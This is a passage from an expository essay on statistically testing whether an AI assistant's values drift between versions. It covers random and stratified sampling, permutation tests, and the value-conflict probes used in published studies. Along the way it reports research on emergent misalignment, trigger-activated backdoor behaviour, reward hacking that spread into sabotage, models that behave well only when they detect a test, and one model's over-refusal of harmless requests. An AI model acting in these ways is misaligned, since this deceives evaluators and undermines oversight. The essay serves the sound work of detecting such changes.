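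Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and explicitly says it is not a universal impossibility result. If the possible systems were much more restricted, for instance to ones that could not represent context at all, a test might identify the right one. He doesn't claim that testing is useless, that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception, or that benchmarks are flawed by design. Benchmarks measure behaviour in the tested situations, and the mistake is to extend their results to other situations without further justification.

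### What a random sample shows

If the test situations are chosen at random from those the system actually meets, matching answers give grounds for concluding that the answers probably match in the untested situations too, though not for certain. This doesn't require a theory of how the system works.

Suppose a tester draws 200 situations at random from the assistant's daily work and puts each of them to the old and the new version. For simplicity, suppose also that each version has a settled verdict on every situation. (Verdicts that vary at random need other methods.) The two versions agree on all 200. If they actually disagree on a share $p$ of all situations, the chance of seeing no disagreement is

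$$(1-p)^{200}$$

This is about 13% if $p$ is 1%, and under 2% if $p$ is 2%. To find the largest $p$ that the result doesn't make too surprising, the tester sets the expression equal to 5% and solves it:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 0.0149$$

The tester can state with 95% confidence that the versions disagree on at most about 1.5% of situations. The 95% describes the procedure: if the true rate is higher than 1.5%, the procedure has less than a 5% chance of finding no disagreements. For large samples, dividing 3 by the number of probes gives almost the same limit.

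A disagreement rate of 1.5% sounds low. For a system that makes a million decisions a day, it allows 14,900 of them to come out differently:

| Probes, all in agreement | Highest disagreement rate (95% confidence) | Changed decisions per million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.49% | 14,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero, but the tester has no evidence that it is. Lowering the limit to one decision a day would take three million probes, each answered by both versions.

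The rate also counts every disagreement equally. Suppose one situation in 10,000 involves a client who has hit her head and asks the assistant to tell nobody. A random sample of 200 situations has only a 2% chance of including one, but a system that makes a million decisions a day would face about a hundred of them daily. The new version could get all of them wrong and still almost certainly pass. A tester who cares about these cases has to include them deliberately when choosing the probes.

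All of this depends on the situations in use being drawn in the same way as the probes. If a share $\alpha$ of real situations is of a kind that the sample could never have included, the limit on disagreement becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha$$

If the tester took all 200 situations from the opening messages of conversations, and 3% of the assistant's decisions come after days of continuous work for one client, the limit on the share of decisions that could have changed rises from 1.5% to 4.4%, or about 44,000 in a million. The assistant could have changed on every decision in those long conversations without affecting the test, so adding more opening messages can never bring the limit below 3%. Users can create the same problem after the test. For example, a daughter who wants to know what her mother has told the assistant might keep rephrasing her question until it is unlike any in the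 sample.

In a simulation, Santos-Grueiro compared agents that had to cross a grid containing lava. In the test layouts, visible guardrails always surrounded the bridge. One agent avoided the lava whether or not there were guardrails. Another took the safe path when it saw many guardrails and a risky shortcut otherwise. In 100,000 simulated test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. When guardrails appeared only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%. Even 100,000 test runs did not reveal this difference, because they all had guardrails and the second agent's good behaviour depended on them.

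He also derives a limit on how much a system's behaviour can differ between testing and use. Let $V$ be the total variation distance between its responses in the two settings, and let $I$ be the amount of information that the system's input carries about which setting it is in, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Then

$$V \le \sqrt{2I}$$

If the input reveals nothing, $I$ is zero and the system must behave the same, on average, in both. A random sample of real situations is meant to achieve this. But the limit loosens quickly as $I$ grows. At only 0.005 nats it already allows a difference of 10 percentage points, and from 0.5 nats upwards it rules out nothing.

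Testing several updates also makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose a developer produces ten candidate updates, each of which changes 1.5% of the assistant's decisions, and releases the first one that agrees with the old version on all 200 probes. Each candidate has roughly a 5% chance of passing. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The 95% confidence therefore holds only for a single test of a version chosen beforehand. A developer who keeps trying until something passes needs a fresh sample for the final check.

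### Changes that turned up far from the training

Two lines of research from 2025 show that real models can also diverge in this way, though in both cases the researchers created the conditions for it.

Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already had safety training and fine-tuned them only on examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. According to a follow-up study, *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then wrote insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and troubling answers to general questions unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model built for coding. On a set of questions the researchers selected, GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time after the fine-tuning and almost never before it.

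The effect did not appear when Betley and colleagues trained control models on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational, for instance for a class on security. The two insecure-code training sets therefore contained similar code but led to very different behaviour in ordinary conversation. Someone who read only the code would have had no reason to predict the difference.

The subject of an update is therefore a poor guide to where its effects will appear. A company that fine-tuned its assistant on programming examples might reasonably test the new version only on programming, and would miss the changes in how it talks to lonely clients. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* describes the effect as an erosion of the model's earlier safety training, which fits the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's point that such training has no special protection in the weights.

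Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. The broader misbehaviour then also appeared only with the trigger, so a tester who didn't use it would have found a well-behaved model, however many ordinary questions they asked.

The other line of research concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended, for example by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported giving a model information about such tricks and then training it on coding tasks from the company's own training where the tricks would work. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to behave badly in ways the training had not rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and attempting to sabotage code.

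The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in chat-style tests, but much of the misbehaviour remained in *agentic* tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools such as a code editor. A tester who compared this model with one that had never learned to cheat, using only chat questions, might have found no difference, while a test with tools would have shown one. Agents do much of the work that could cause serious damage, so a probe set of only conversations leaves out the more dangerous part of a system's behaviour.

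The experiment doesn't show that released models have such a gap, because the researchers supplied the knowledge of the tricks and picked tasks on which the tricks worked. They also found remedies, including more varied safety training that covered more than chat. That supports the simplest reading of the result, that the safety training changed behaviour in the kinds of situation it covered and much less in others.

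### Whether networks are smooth enough

People who work with neural networks may find Moore's coin-counting machine irrelevant, because training doesn't usually produce systems that behave perfectly 200 times and then do something bizarre. Networks are useful because they respond to new inputs much as they do to similar ones they have seen, and two versions of an assistant share most of their training. On this view, if two versions give matching answers on a good sample of situations, that is strong evidence that they would also match on similar situations, and a few hundred probes may be enough.

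The argument can be made exact. Let $D(x)$ be the distance between the two versions' response distributions in situation $x$, and suppose that $D$ can change by at most $L$ for each unit of distance between situations. If the versions match exactly on a probe, then in any situation within distance $r$ of that probe

$$D(x) \le L\,r$$

So if every situation the assistant will meet is close enough to a probe, matching answers on the probes limit the difference everywhere. Like Chow's guarantee, this one comes from a finite test but depends on a number the tester has to know beforehand. For Chow that number was the maximum number of states, and here it is $L$. If two similar situations give very different results, the tester learns that $L$ is at least a certain size, but no finite test can show that it is no larger.

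Covering all the situations would also take a very large number of tests. Zhang and colleagues' 625 contexts varied only four features. Ten features at five levels each would produce $5^{10}$ contexts, or nearly 9.8 million, and describing a real conversation takes far more than ten features. A tester can ignore most features if they don't affect the answers, but someone has to find out which ones those are.

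People's sense of which situations are close can be a poor guide to how a model treats them. In the fine-tuning experiment, insecure code and general conversation seemed far apart to people, yet a change in one came with a change in the other. This partly supports the believer in smoothness, because the change spread so widely that a broad set of probes would have had a good chance of finding it. If a model gives a troubling answer to some question 20% of the time, the probability of seeing at least one such answer in 20 independent tries is almost 99%. A bigger worry for a tester is a change confined to a few situations, like the misbehaviour that depended on a trigger. There, a single phrase separated good behaviour from bad, so two prompts that looked almost identical to a human reader could get very different answers.

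Santos-Grueiro considers a related objection, that training favours simple solutions and so would tend to rule out a system that behaves one way in tests and another way outside them. He replies that he had little trouble producing a small language model that complied perfectly when its prompt indicated a test and behaved differently when it did not. This shows that such systems can exist and are not very hard to make. It does not show whether ordinary training produces them by accident, because he set out to make one.

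The Anthropic result is better evidence on that point, since the safety training was standard and wasn't designed to leave a gap. Its effect reached other chat-style situations, as smoothness would predict, but largely stopped where the model began to work with tools. If that is typical, a developer can roughly predict where a sample will mislead, because the developer knows which kinds of situation the latest training covered. The client and the auditor generally don't have that information, and they couldn't detect an update that changed only the assistant's behaviour with tools by testing it in conversation.

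## Choosing the situations to test

Whether a probe set is adequate depends on the claim being tested. A modest set is enough to test the claim that an update didn't change how the assistant books taxis, but testing the claim that it didn't change the assistant's values takes a very broad set, including long conversations and work with tools. In either case, the set must cover the kinds of situation the claim is about and include probes that would get different answers if the values had changed.

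It is hard to choose situations that both resemble real use and reveal a system's values. Most of an assistant's daily work is routine, and a routine request gets much the same answer whatever the system's values are, so a set that resembles real use will mostly contain situations that reveal little about them. Hard dilemmas may reveal a great deal, but about situations that clients rarely face.

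An average over the probes can hide a large change in a few of them. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them questions unrelated to medicine. A trial run covered seven dimensions of behaviour, such as whether a model accepts human oversight or seeks resources beyond what its task needs. The overall score did not change, but self-interest fell by about 18 points.

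Kaplan had picked the two dimensions that shifted most, and luck might have contributed to those shifts, so he then wrote new questions for them. On the new questions, self-interest fell by 12 points. Probes chosen by looking at results need the same check on fresh data.

### Samples of real use

A tester can draw past requests at random from the system's own traffic and put them to the old and new versions, without any theory about which situations matter. This detects common changes, including mundane ones that nobody would think to test for, but it misses rare situations, however serious they are. Usually only the operator has the logs, so an outside auditor may have to use conversations that users have published.

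*Stratified sampling* deals with the shortage of rare cases. The tester sorts situations into kinds, draws a chosen number of probes from each kind, and afterwards weights the results by how often each kind occurs in real use. Suppose that 90% of the assistant's decisions are routine, 9.9% involve something a client has told it in confidence, and 0.1% are emergencies. The tester draws 100 probes of each kind and counts how many verdicts differ between the two versions (assuming again that each version has a settled verdict):

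| Kind of situation | Share of real use | Changed verdicts | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 90% | 1 of 100 | 0.90% |
| Confidences | 9.9% | 10 of 100 | 0.99% |
| Emergencies | 0.1% | 40 of 100 | 0.04% |

Without weights, the disagreement rate would be 51 out of 300, or 17%, which is far too high for real use because a third of the probes are emergencies. With $w_k$ for the share of each kind and $\hat p_k$ for its measured rate, the estimate for real use is

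$$\hat p = \sum_k w_k\, \hat p_k = 0.0090 + 0.0099 + 0.0004 = 0.0193$$

So about 19,300 decisions in a million would come out differently, and 400 of those would be emergencies. The rate for emergencies is now measured separately, but the overall rate is a little less precise. Its standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is 0.94 percentage points, compared with 0.79 for a simple random sample of the same size, because only 100 of the probes cover the routine work that makes up most of the total.

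The weights can be wrong, and this affects some conclusions much more than others. If emergencies actually make up 1% of decisions, with routine work correspondingly rarer, the overall estimate rises only from 1.9% to 2.3%, but the number of changed emergencies rises tenfold, to 4,000 per million decisions. A tester who keeps separate results for each kind of situation can recalculate the estimate when patterns of use shift, without rerunning any probes.

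The logs may contain few emergencies, so someone usually has to write probes for them, using incident reports, near misses and the knowledge of people such as nurses. These probes detect the changes that would do the most damage, but they miss mild changes in everyday behaviour and any disaster their writers did not imagine.

### Conflicts between values

Situations in which values conflict are good for detecting a change in an AI system's priorities. If a client asks the assistant to hide a fall, it has to choose between discretion and concern for her safety, and its answer shows which it puts first. A request for a soup recipe does not show this, because both values lead to the same answer.

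Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) built the largest collection of such probes for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. They were looking for places where a *model specification*, the document in which a developer sets out how its models should behave, contradicts itself or leaves the answer open. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in conversations with users. They drew 150,000 random pairs from the list and had a language model write, for each pair, a user request that forced a trade-off between the two values.

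Because these first requests were often mild, the researchers tripled the number by adding variants in which the user already leans towards one of the values. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will halve IT costs. Three models (Claude 4 Opus, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3) each wrote about a third of the requests. After the researchers removed refusals and unfinished texts, more than 410,000 requests remained. The main analysis covers a more varied subset of about 300,000.

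Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then answered. Asking a model to grade the answers directly gave unreliable numbers, so the researchers first had Claude 4 Opus describe, for each request, a range of possible answers from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6). A model then matched each real answer to that scale. If $r_i^v$ is the score of model $i$ for value $v$, the disagreement on request $x$ is the larger of two standard deviations, one for each value in the pair:

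$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}\big(r_1^v, \dots, r_{12}^v\big)$$

The researchers counted disagreement as high when $D(x) \ge 1.5$. A standard deviation is never more than half the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so this threshold guarantees that at least two models are 3 or more points apart. Six models at 5 and six at 2 would just reach it. If eleven models give the same score, the twelfth must be six points away to reach it. The measure therefore favours requests that divide the models into larger groups, but a system whose values had drifted might well be the only one to disagree. The researchers looked for such cases separately, by counting how often one model differs strongly from at least nine of the others.

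At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet, which come from the same company and generation, disagreed strongly on 9,245 requests even after the researchers thinned out similar ones.

Disagreement among models also pointed to problems in the rules. Three judge models checked the answers of five OpenAI models against OpenAI's detailed public specification. All five answers fell short of it in 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and in 5.1% of the requests on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed. Where the rules don't settle an answer, training probably hasn't settled it firmly either, so an update could easily change it. These requests are therefore promising for detecting drift, although the study did not test this.

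The evidence is limited because the three judges agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.42, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement). In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the researchers add that the list of values leans towards those that Claude expresses and that the judges of disagreement were mostly Claude models. Safety measures also blocked many requests to generate dangerous scenarios, so real biological and chemical risks are underrepresented. A large set of dilemmas therefore cannot replace the probes that people write for rare disasters.

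### Why unanimous answers carry little information

The stress test uses an idea from machine learning called query by committee. Researchers train several models on the same data and collect correct answers only for the cases where the models disagree, because they expect to learn little from the rest.

Suppose the updated assistant may still be discreet, or may now go along with whoever pays for the service. Either version would refuse 99% of the time to help a stranger forge a client's signature, so a refusal doesn't change the odds between the two possibilities. Now suppose the daughter, who pays, asks about her mother's fall. The discreet version keeps quiet 90% of the time and the compliant one 30%, so a single silence triples the odds that the assistant is still discreet. Five silences in five fresh conversations multiply the odds by $3^5 = 243$.

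A few unanimous probes still belong in the set because a single changed answer can be important, as when an assistant that always refused to forge signatures agrees to do it. But the tester learns very little from hundreds of such probes that all pass.

The most sensitive probes are those on which the system itself wavers, which one might call its tipping points. Recall that a model converts scores into probabilities. Suppose an update raises the score of one verdict by a single point relative to the other. If the system gave that verdict 50% of the time, it now gives it 73% of the time. If it started at 95%, it moves only to 98%, and from 99% it moves to 99.6%. With $n$ sampled answers, the precision with which a tester can measure a small shift in the scores is proportional to

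$$n\,p\,(1-p)$$

where $p$ is the probability of the verdict. A probe at 99% therefore needs about 25 times as many answers as a probe at 50% to give the same precision.

Kaplan ran into this ceiling. When his main model reasoned before answering, a judge grading from 1 to 7 gave the top mark to 97% of the replies from the version trained only on correct advice. That left no room for better answers to score higher and little room for subtle differences to show. A second version, trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful, differed from the first by about 1 point on the self-interest questions, but by 30 points with reasoning switched off. Kaplan thinks the ceiling explains only part of this gap. Whatever the explanation, a probe set should include both reasoning settings, because the setting is part of the situation.

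To find a tipping point, the tester can vary one feature, such as how badly the client was hurt, until the assistant's answers split about evenly. A committee of other models can't replace this step, because twelve models may divide six against six while each is certain of its answer. At a tipping point, though, almost any change can shift the assistant's answers, including a rewording that has nothing to do with values. Tests at tipping points also miss changes far from those points, such as bad behaviour that appears only with a trigger.

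### One message or a whole conversation

Most of the probes so far consist of a single message. People who want the assistant to give way often try more than once, and a version that gives way after fewer attempts than its predecessor could still pass every single-message test.

Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, built a benchmark called MANTA to measure this for animal welfare. It contains 1,088 conversations of five turns each. The first turn is an ordinary request where an animal's welfare is at stake but isn't mentioned, such as a question about which citrus-spray bark collar to buy. The second asks the model for its position. In the last three, the user pushes back with three of five kinds of pressure: social, cultural, economic, pragmatic and epistemic (casting doubt on the facts). The researchers fixed the kinds of pressure, their order and their strength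 before any model answered. One score measures whether the model raised the animal's welfare unprompted in the first turn, and another measures how well it kept to its stated position in the last three.

Four of the seven models the researchers tested ranked differently on noticing the issue than on holding their position. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite came fifth for noticing and last for holding its position. Mistral Small came last for noticing but held its position better than Gemini and Grok 4.3. The researchers treat these reversals as their main argument for testing over several turns.

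The argument is weak because the two scores measure different traits. A model may overlook the dog in a question about collars and still defend the dog stubbornly once someone raises the subject. Comparing a model's position in the second turn with its position in the fifth would be a better way to show that extra turns matter. The researchers do report that all seven models had a lower average over the three pressure turns than over the whole conversation, which suggests that pressure weakens positions.

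Scoring long conversations is also hard. On the pressure turns, the automated judge's scores correlated only moderately with human experts' scores (0.47), and the experts' scores correlated even less with one another (0.21). The judge was more lenient by 0.27 on a 0-to-1 scale, partly because it treated hedged statements as firmer than the experts did. Kaplan argues that a judge's constant bias cancels out when a tester compares two versions of one system, unless the judge can't detect the change. Hedging seems to be hard for this judge to detect, so a new version that had begun to hedge its commitments might score the same as the old one.

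Conversations are also hard to compare before and after a change. By the third turn, the context includes the system's own earlier replies, so the two versions are no longer answering the same prompt, even if the user's side follows a fixed plan. The tester can instead give the new version the baseline conversation, including the old version's replies, and have it write only the last answer. Both versions then answer the same prompt, but the new version has to continue from replies it might never have written.

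### Searching for differences nobody predicted

Every probe so far depends on someone's guess about what might change. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) starts from the models' answers instead. The method groups similar prompts and collects free-form answers to them from the original and the modified model. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a sentence describing how the two models differ. Another language model is given that sentence and new answers, without being told which model wrote them, and scores which model each answer seems to come from. The sentence is kept only if these scores separate the two models better than chance, after correcting for the number of sentences tested.

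To check the method, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. In every run, at least one group of prompts unrelated to the persona led to a correct description of it.

They then tried real modifications, including a technique that rewrites single facts inside a model's weights. After ten such edits to Llama 3 8B, standard personality probes, which compare the probability of "Yes" with that of "No", showed almost no shift. But in free-form answers, the edited model often digressed into politics in Albania, Belarus or the USSR (one of the edits concerned Albania's capital), and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. A test that recorded only yes-or-no verdicts would have missed both changes.

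The method doesn't specify in advance what counts as a difference, but the tester still has to choose the prompts. When the researchers examined a model trained to forget Harry Potter, none of the 135 descriptions from personality prompts held up, but about 10 of the 50 from prompts about particular people and things did. A tester who used only the personality prompts would have reported no side effects. The researchers also warn that they may miss rare failures because they compare typical answers. This kind of search works best for finding candidates for new probes.

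### Frozen probes and fresh ones

A probe set that never changes allows the cleanest comparison, since the tester can match each new answer with an old answer to the same question. But a model that faces the same evaluations repeatedly may adapt to them, especially if the results feed into its learning. AI researcher Stephanie Chan gives this warning in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, the slides for a keynote at the 2025 CoLLAS conference, updated in 2026.

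Keeping the answers out of the training data does not remove the problem, even if nobody cheats, because the developer still uses the results to decide which updates to release. Suppose each update randomly moves behaviour that varies independently of the probes up or down by 2 points, and the developer discards any update that changes the probed behaviour. After 20 releases, the probed behaviour is where it started, but the other behaviour has typically drifted about 9 points, as it would have without a test.

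Fresh probes avoid this but lose the matching. Suppose an assistant's rate of keeping secrets varies from probe to probe with a standard deviation of 25 points, because some secrets are much harder to keep than others. Two separate random sets of 100 probes will then give averages that differ by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{2} \times \frac{25}{\sqrt{100}} \approx 3.5 \text{ points}$$

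even if the assistant hasn't changed and the tester samples each answer so often that no other noise remains. With the same 100 probes on both dates, this error disappears.

The dilemma is hardest for people who can no longer run the old system. A developer with a snapshot of it can write new probes at any time and run them on both versions, which gives fresh situations with matched answers. A customer without a snapshot can record answers to, say, 2,400 probes on day 0 and use a different 200 of them each month for a year. Each batch then has a baseline, and no earlier release decision has depended on it. But the reserve can't include situations that nobody thought of on day 0, and if the vendor runs the model, the prompts have already passed through the vendor's servers.

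Chan also suggests *metamorphic testing*, which doesn't need a baseline. The tester checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant feature changes. A self-driving car should respect traffic laws equally by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. An assistant should likewise keep a secret whether the client writes in Polish or English. Such checks catch new inconsistencies but not a uniform shift, since an assistant that betrays everyone's secrets would pass. Chan notes that nobody has yet applied the technique to continually learning models and doubts that it would be sufficient.

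The cost of running the test also matters. In one of Chan's scenarios, every Fortune 500 company runs its own model that updates each minute, and no current evaluation is cheap enough to run on all those models that often.

The closest thing developers have to a frozen probe set is the benchmarks they report in *system cards*, the documents that accompany new models. A benchmark that appears in the cards of successive models allows a fixed comparison between them, but many of these benchmarks measure ability rather than values. The stress test, which focused on values, put the same requests to five Claude models from different releases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes refused harmless requests, a tendency that was much weaker in later versions.

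Outside researchers have also compared versions. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. The model's name had not changed, but in long conversations the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed by the second test.

### When a model can recognise the test

All of these comparisons assume that a system treats a probe as it would treat a real request. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell the two apart. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each transcript was. The evaluations included some from developers' recent system cards. They chose up to five questions separately for each model, because a question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

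The reported score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three commercial families. Anthropic's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.88 to 0.89, OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.80 to 0.83, and Google's from 0.76 to 0.87.

The figures depend partly on the choice of transcripts. Every model that judged them rated conversations as more like real use when a Claude model had replied, so a different mixture can change the ranking. The researchers regard their measurements as an upper bound on how often models recognize tests, because they asked the models outright. A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested without being prompted, or may consider it and behave the same.

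Kaplan's results are somewhat reassuring about models recognising the questions as tests. Two judge models rated his questions about 6 out of 7 for looking like a test, but the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no more or less drift than the others. In one condition, the model mentioned being tested in its reasoning on 75% of the questions, and its answers did not shift at all. But these were small open models, and he doesn't rule out an effect. He also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of another model because that model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

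For a comparison over time, a change in recognition is worse than a constant level of it. Suppose the day-0 assistant treats half of the probes as tests. It tells the daughter about the fall 10% of the time when it does so and 40% when it doesn't, so the tester measures 25%. The day-180 assistant is better at spotting tests and treats 80% of the probes as such. It still tells the daughter 10% of the time in those cases, but 85% of the time otherwise, and the tester again measures

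$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 85\% = 25\%$$

The probe shows no change, but the assistant now betrays its client 85% of the time in real use, up from 40%, if nothing there looks like a test.

The reverse can happen too. If only the recognition rate had risen, from 50% to 80%, the measured rate would have fallen from 25% to 16%, and the tester would have reported an improvement even though the assistant treated real clients exactly as before.

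Natural wording helps keep recognition low, and MANTA's opening messages have the casual style and small imperfections of real users' messages. Li and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of recognition beside every safety result. For a test of drift, that means measuring recognition of each probe at both dates, with the same questions.

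## Testing whether two models answer from the same distribution

An unchanged assistant that keeps its client's secret 70% of the time will give opposite verdicts on day 0 and day 180 in 42% of comparisons. If its rate has fallen to 45% by day 180, the verdicts will differ in 52%, so one mismatch is nearly as likely from an unchanged assistant as from a changed one. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) make the same point about language models in general in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*. Each answer is one draw from a distribution, so a tester has to sample many answers and compare the distributions.

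### Randomness at temperature 0

Sampling many answers takes time and money, and setting the temperature to 0 doesn't reliably remove the need for it. The software then always picks the token with the highest score, but the same prompt often still produces different texts. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports an experiment in which the open model Qwen3-235B received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

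The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard arithmetic software, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is rounded away when added to the huge number, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. A server handles requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a tester can't see or control. When the researchers replaced the routines with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 texts were identical. Adding in a fixed order was slower. In a separate trial, the improved version took 42 seconds for work that the standard software did in 26.

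*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes two remedies. Fixing the *seed*, the number from which the software generates its random draws, makes the sampling repeatable. Removing the numerical differences requires the server's calculations to be independent of the batch. Users can sometimes set a seed, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that hardware and batch settings are often beyond their control.

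Numerical noise also matters at higher temperatures. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran four open models repeatedly on single processors and recorded how token probabilities varied between runs. Probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 varied much less. Probes on which the assistant wavers are therefore the most exposed to this noise, and they are also the most sensitive to a real change.

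Even perfect repeatability wouldn't solve the problem, because at temperature 0 the tester sees only the assistant's most common answer, which can stay the same while the probabilities of its answers shift.

### The permutation test

The *two-sample problem* is to decide whether two distributions, $P$ and $Q$, are equal, given a sample of answers from each. The tester assumes that $P = Q$ and computes a *p-value*, the probability under that assumption of a difference at least as large as the one observed. By convention, the tester rejects the assumption when the p-value is below 5%. The test then wrongly flags an unchanged system as changed in at most about one comparison in 20.

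A permutation test finds the p-value without assuming anything about the shape of the distributions. If nothing has changed, the date on each answer is an arbitrary label, and swapping the labels shouldn't matter. For the assistant that kept the secret 14 times out of 20 on day 0 and 9 times out of 20 on day 180, the steps are:

1. Measure the gap between the two samples, which is 25 points.
2. Put all 40 answers in one pile, which contains 23 that keep the secret and 17 that don't.
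3. Shuffle the pile, deal it into two groups of 20 and measure the gap between the groups.
4. Repeat the shuffle $B$ times and count the number $c$ of gaps, in either direction, that are at least 25 points.
5. Compute the p-value as

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}$$

The 1s added to the numerator and denominator count the real arrangement as one of the possible arrangements, so the p-value can never be zero. With 999 shuffles, about 200 will produce a gap of 25 points or more, giving a p-value of about 0.20.

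In an example this small, the tester can also work out the exact answer. There are about 138 billion ways to deal the 40 answers into two groups of 20, and the probability that the first group gets $k$ of the 23 kept secrets is

$$P(k) = \frac{\binom{23}{k}\binom{17}{20-k}}{\binom{40}{20}}$$

Adding up the probabilities for $k = 14$ and above gives 10.0%. A gap at least as large in the other direction ($k = 9$ or below) is equally likely, so the p-value is 20.0%. An unchanged assistant would produce a gap at least this large in about one comparison out of five, so the fall from 70% to 45% is not significant at the 5% level. With 23 kept secrets in total, even 15 against 8 would have given a p-value of 5.4%, so the tester would have needed at least 16 against 7 for a significant result.

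A non-significant result doesn't show that the assistant is unchanged. The *power* of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size when the difference exists. If the true rates were 70% and 45%, a test with 20 answers at each date would reach significance only about 25% of the time. Reaching 80% power would take between 60 and 70 answers at each date. Showing that two systems are close enough to count as the same requires a different kind of test, with a stated tolerance for how much they can differ.

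The method assumes that, if nothing has changed, the answers are *exchangeable*, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable. Twenty answers from one long conversation would break this assumption, because each would depend on the ones before it. Answers collected within one minute might also break it, because they would share the same server state. Collecting each answer in a fresh conversation, spread over several hours, is safer.

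### Pooling many probes

A probe set contains many probes, and a change too small to show on one of them can show on all of them together. Suppose that the tester collects 20 answers per probe at each date and that the assistant's rate moves by the same number of points on every probe. For rates near 50%, where chance variation is greatest, the smallest shift that a test at the 5% level detects with 80% power is roughly

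$$2.8\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{N}}$$

where $N$ is the total number of answers at each date:

| Probes | Answers at each date | Smallest shift detected with 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 44 points |
| 5 | 100 | 20 points |
| 20 | 400 | 10 points |
| 100 | 2,000 | 4 points |

The tester has to shuffle the answers within each probe because the test assumes that shuffled answers are interchangeable if the assistant hasn't changed. Answers to different probes, such as a refusal to forge a signature and a promise to keep a secret, aren't interchangeable even then.

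Averaging the shifts works only if most of them go the same way. If an update makes the assistant more discreet about health and less discreet about money, the average may not move. One solution is to compute a separate p-value for each probe and combine them. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard ways to do this. The paper is about telling language models apart by features of their writing, such as sentiment and range of vocabulary, but the arithmetic is the same for probes.

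The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten probes at least one p-value must be below 0.5%. Fisher's method adds up the evidence from $k$ independent tests with p-values $P_1, \dots, P_k$:

$$\Psi = -2\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln P_i$$

If nothing has changed, $\Psi$ follows a chi-squared distribution with $2k$ degrees of freedom. Suppose ten probes each give a p-value of 0.20, as in the running example. None comes near the Bonferroni threshold, but Fisher's method gives $\Psi = 32.2$ and a combined p-value of 0.041, which is significant.

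The Bonferroni test is better than Fisher's method at detecting a large change confined to one probe. If 99 out of 100 probes show no change and the remaining one, about sedating a client without her consent, has a p-value of 0.0001, that probe passes the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0005. It contributes about 18 to Fisher's sum, which would be near 200 even without a change and typically varies by 20, so Fisher's method would probably miss it. A tester who worries about both kinds of change can run both tests, each at half the usual significance level.

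### Comparing whole texts

The comparisons so far reduce each answer to a verdict. Comparing complete texts is harder. Several research groups have built tests for this, usually because customers want to know whether a company is running the model it advertises. A provider can save money by *quantizing* a model, which means storing its weights with fewer digits, and may not tell its customers.

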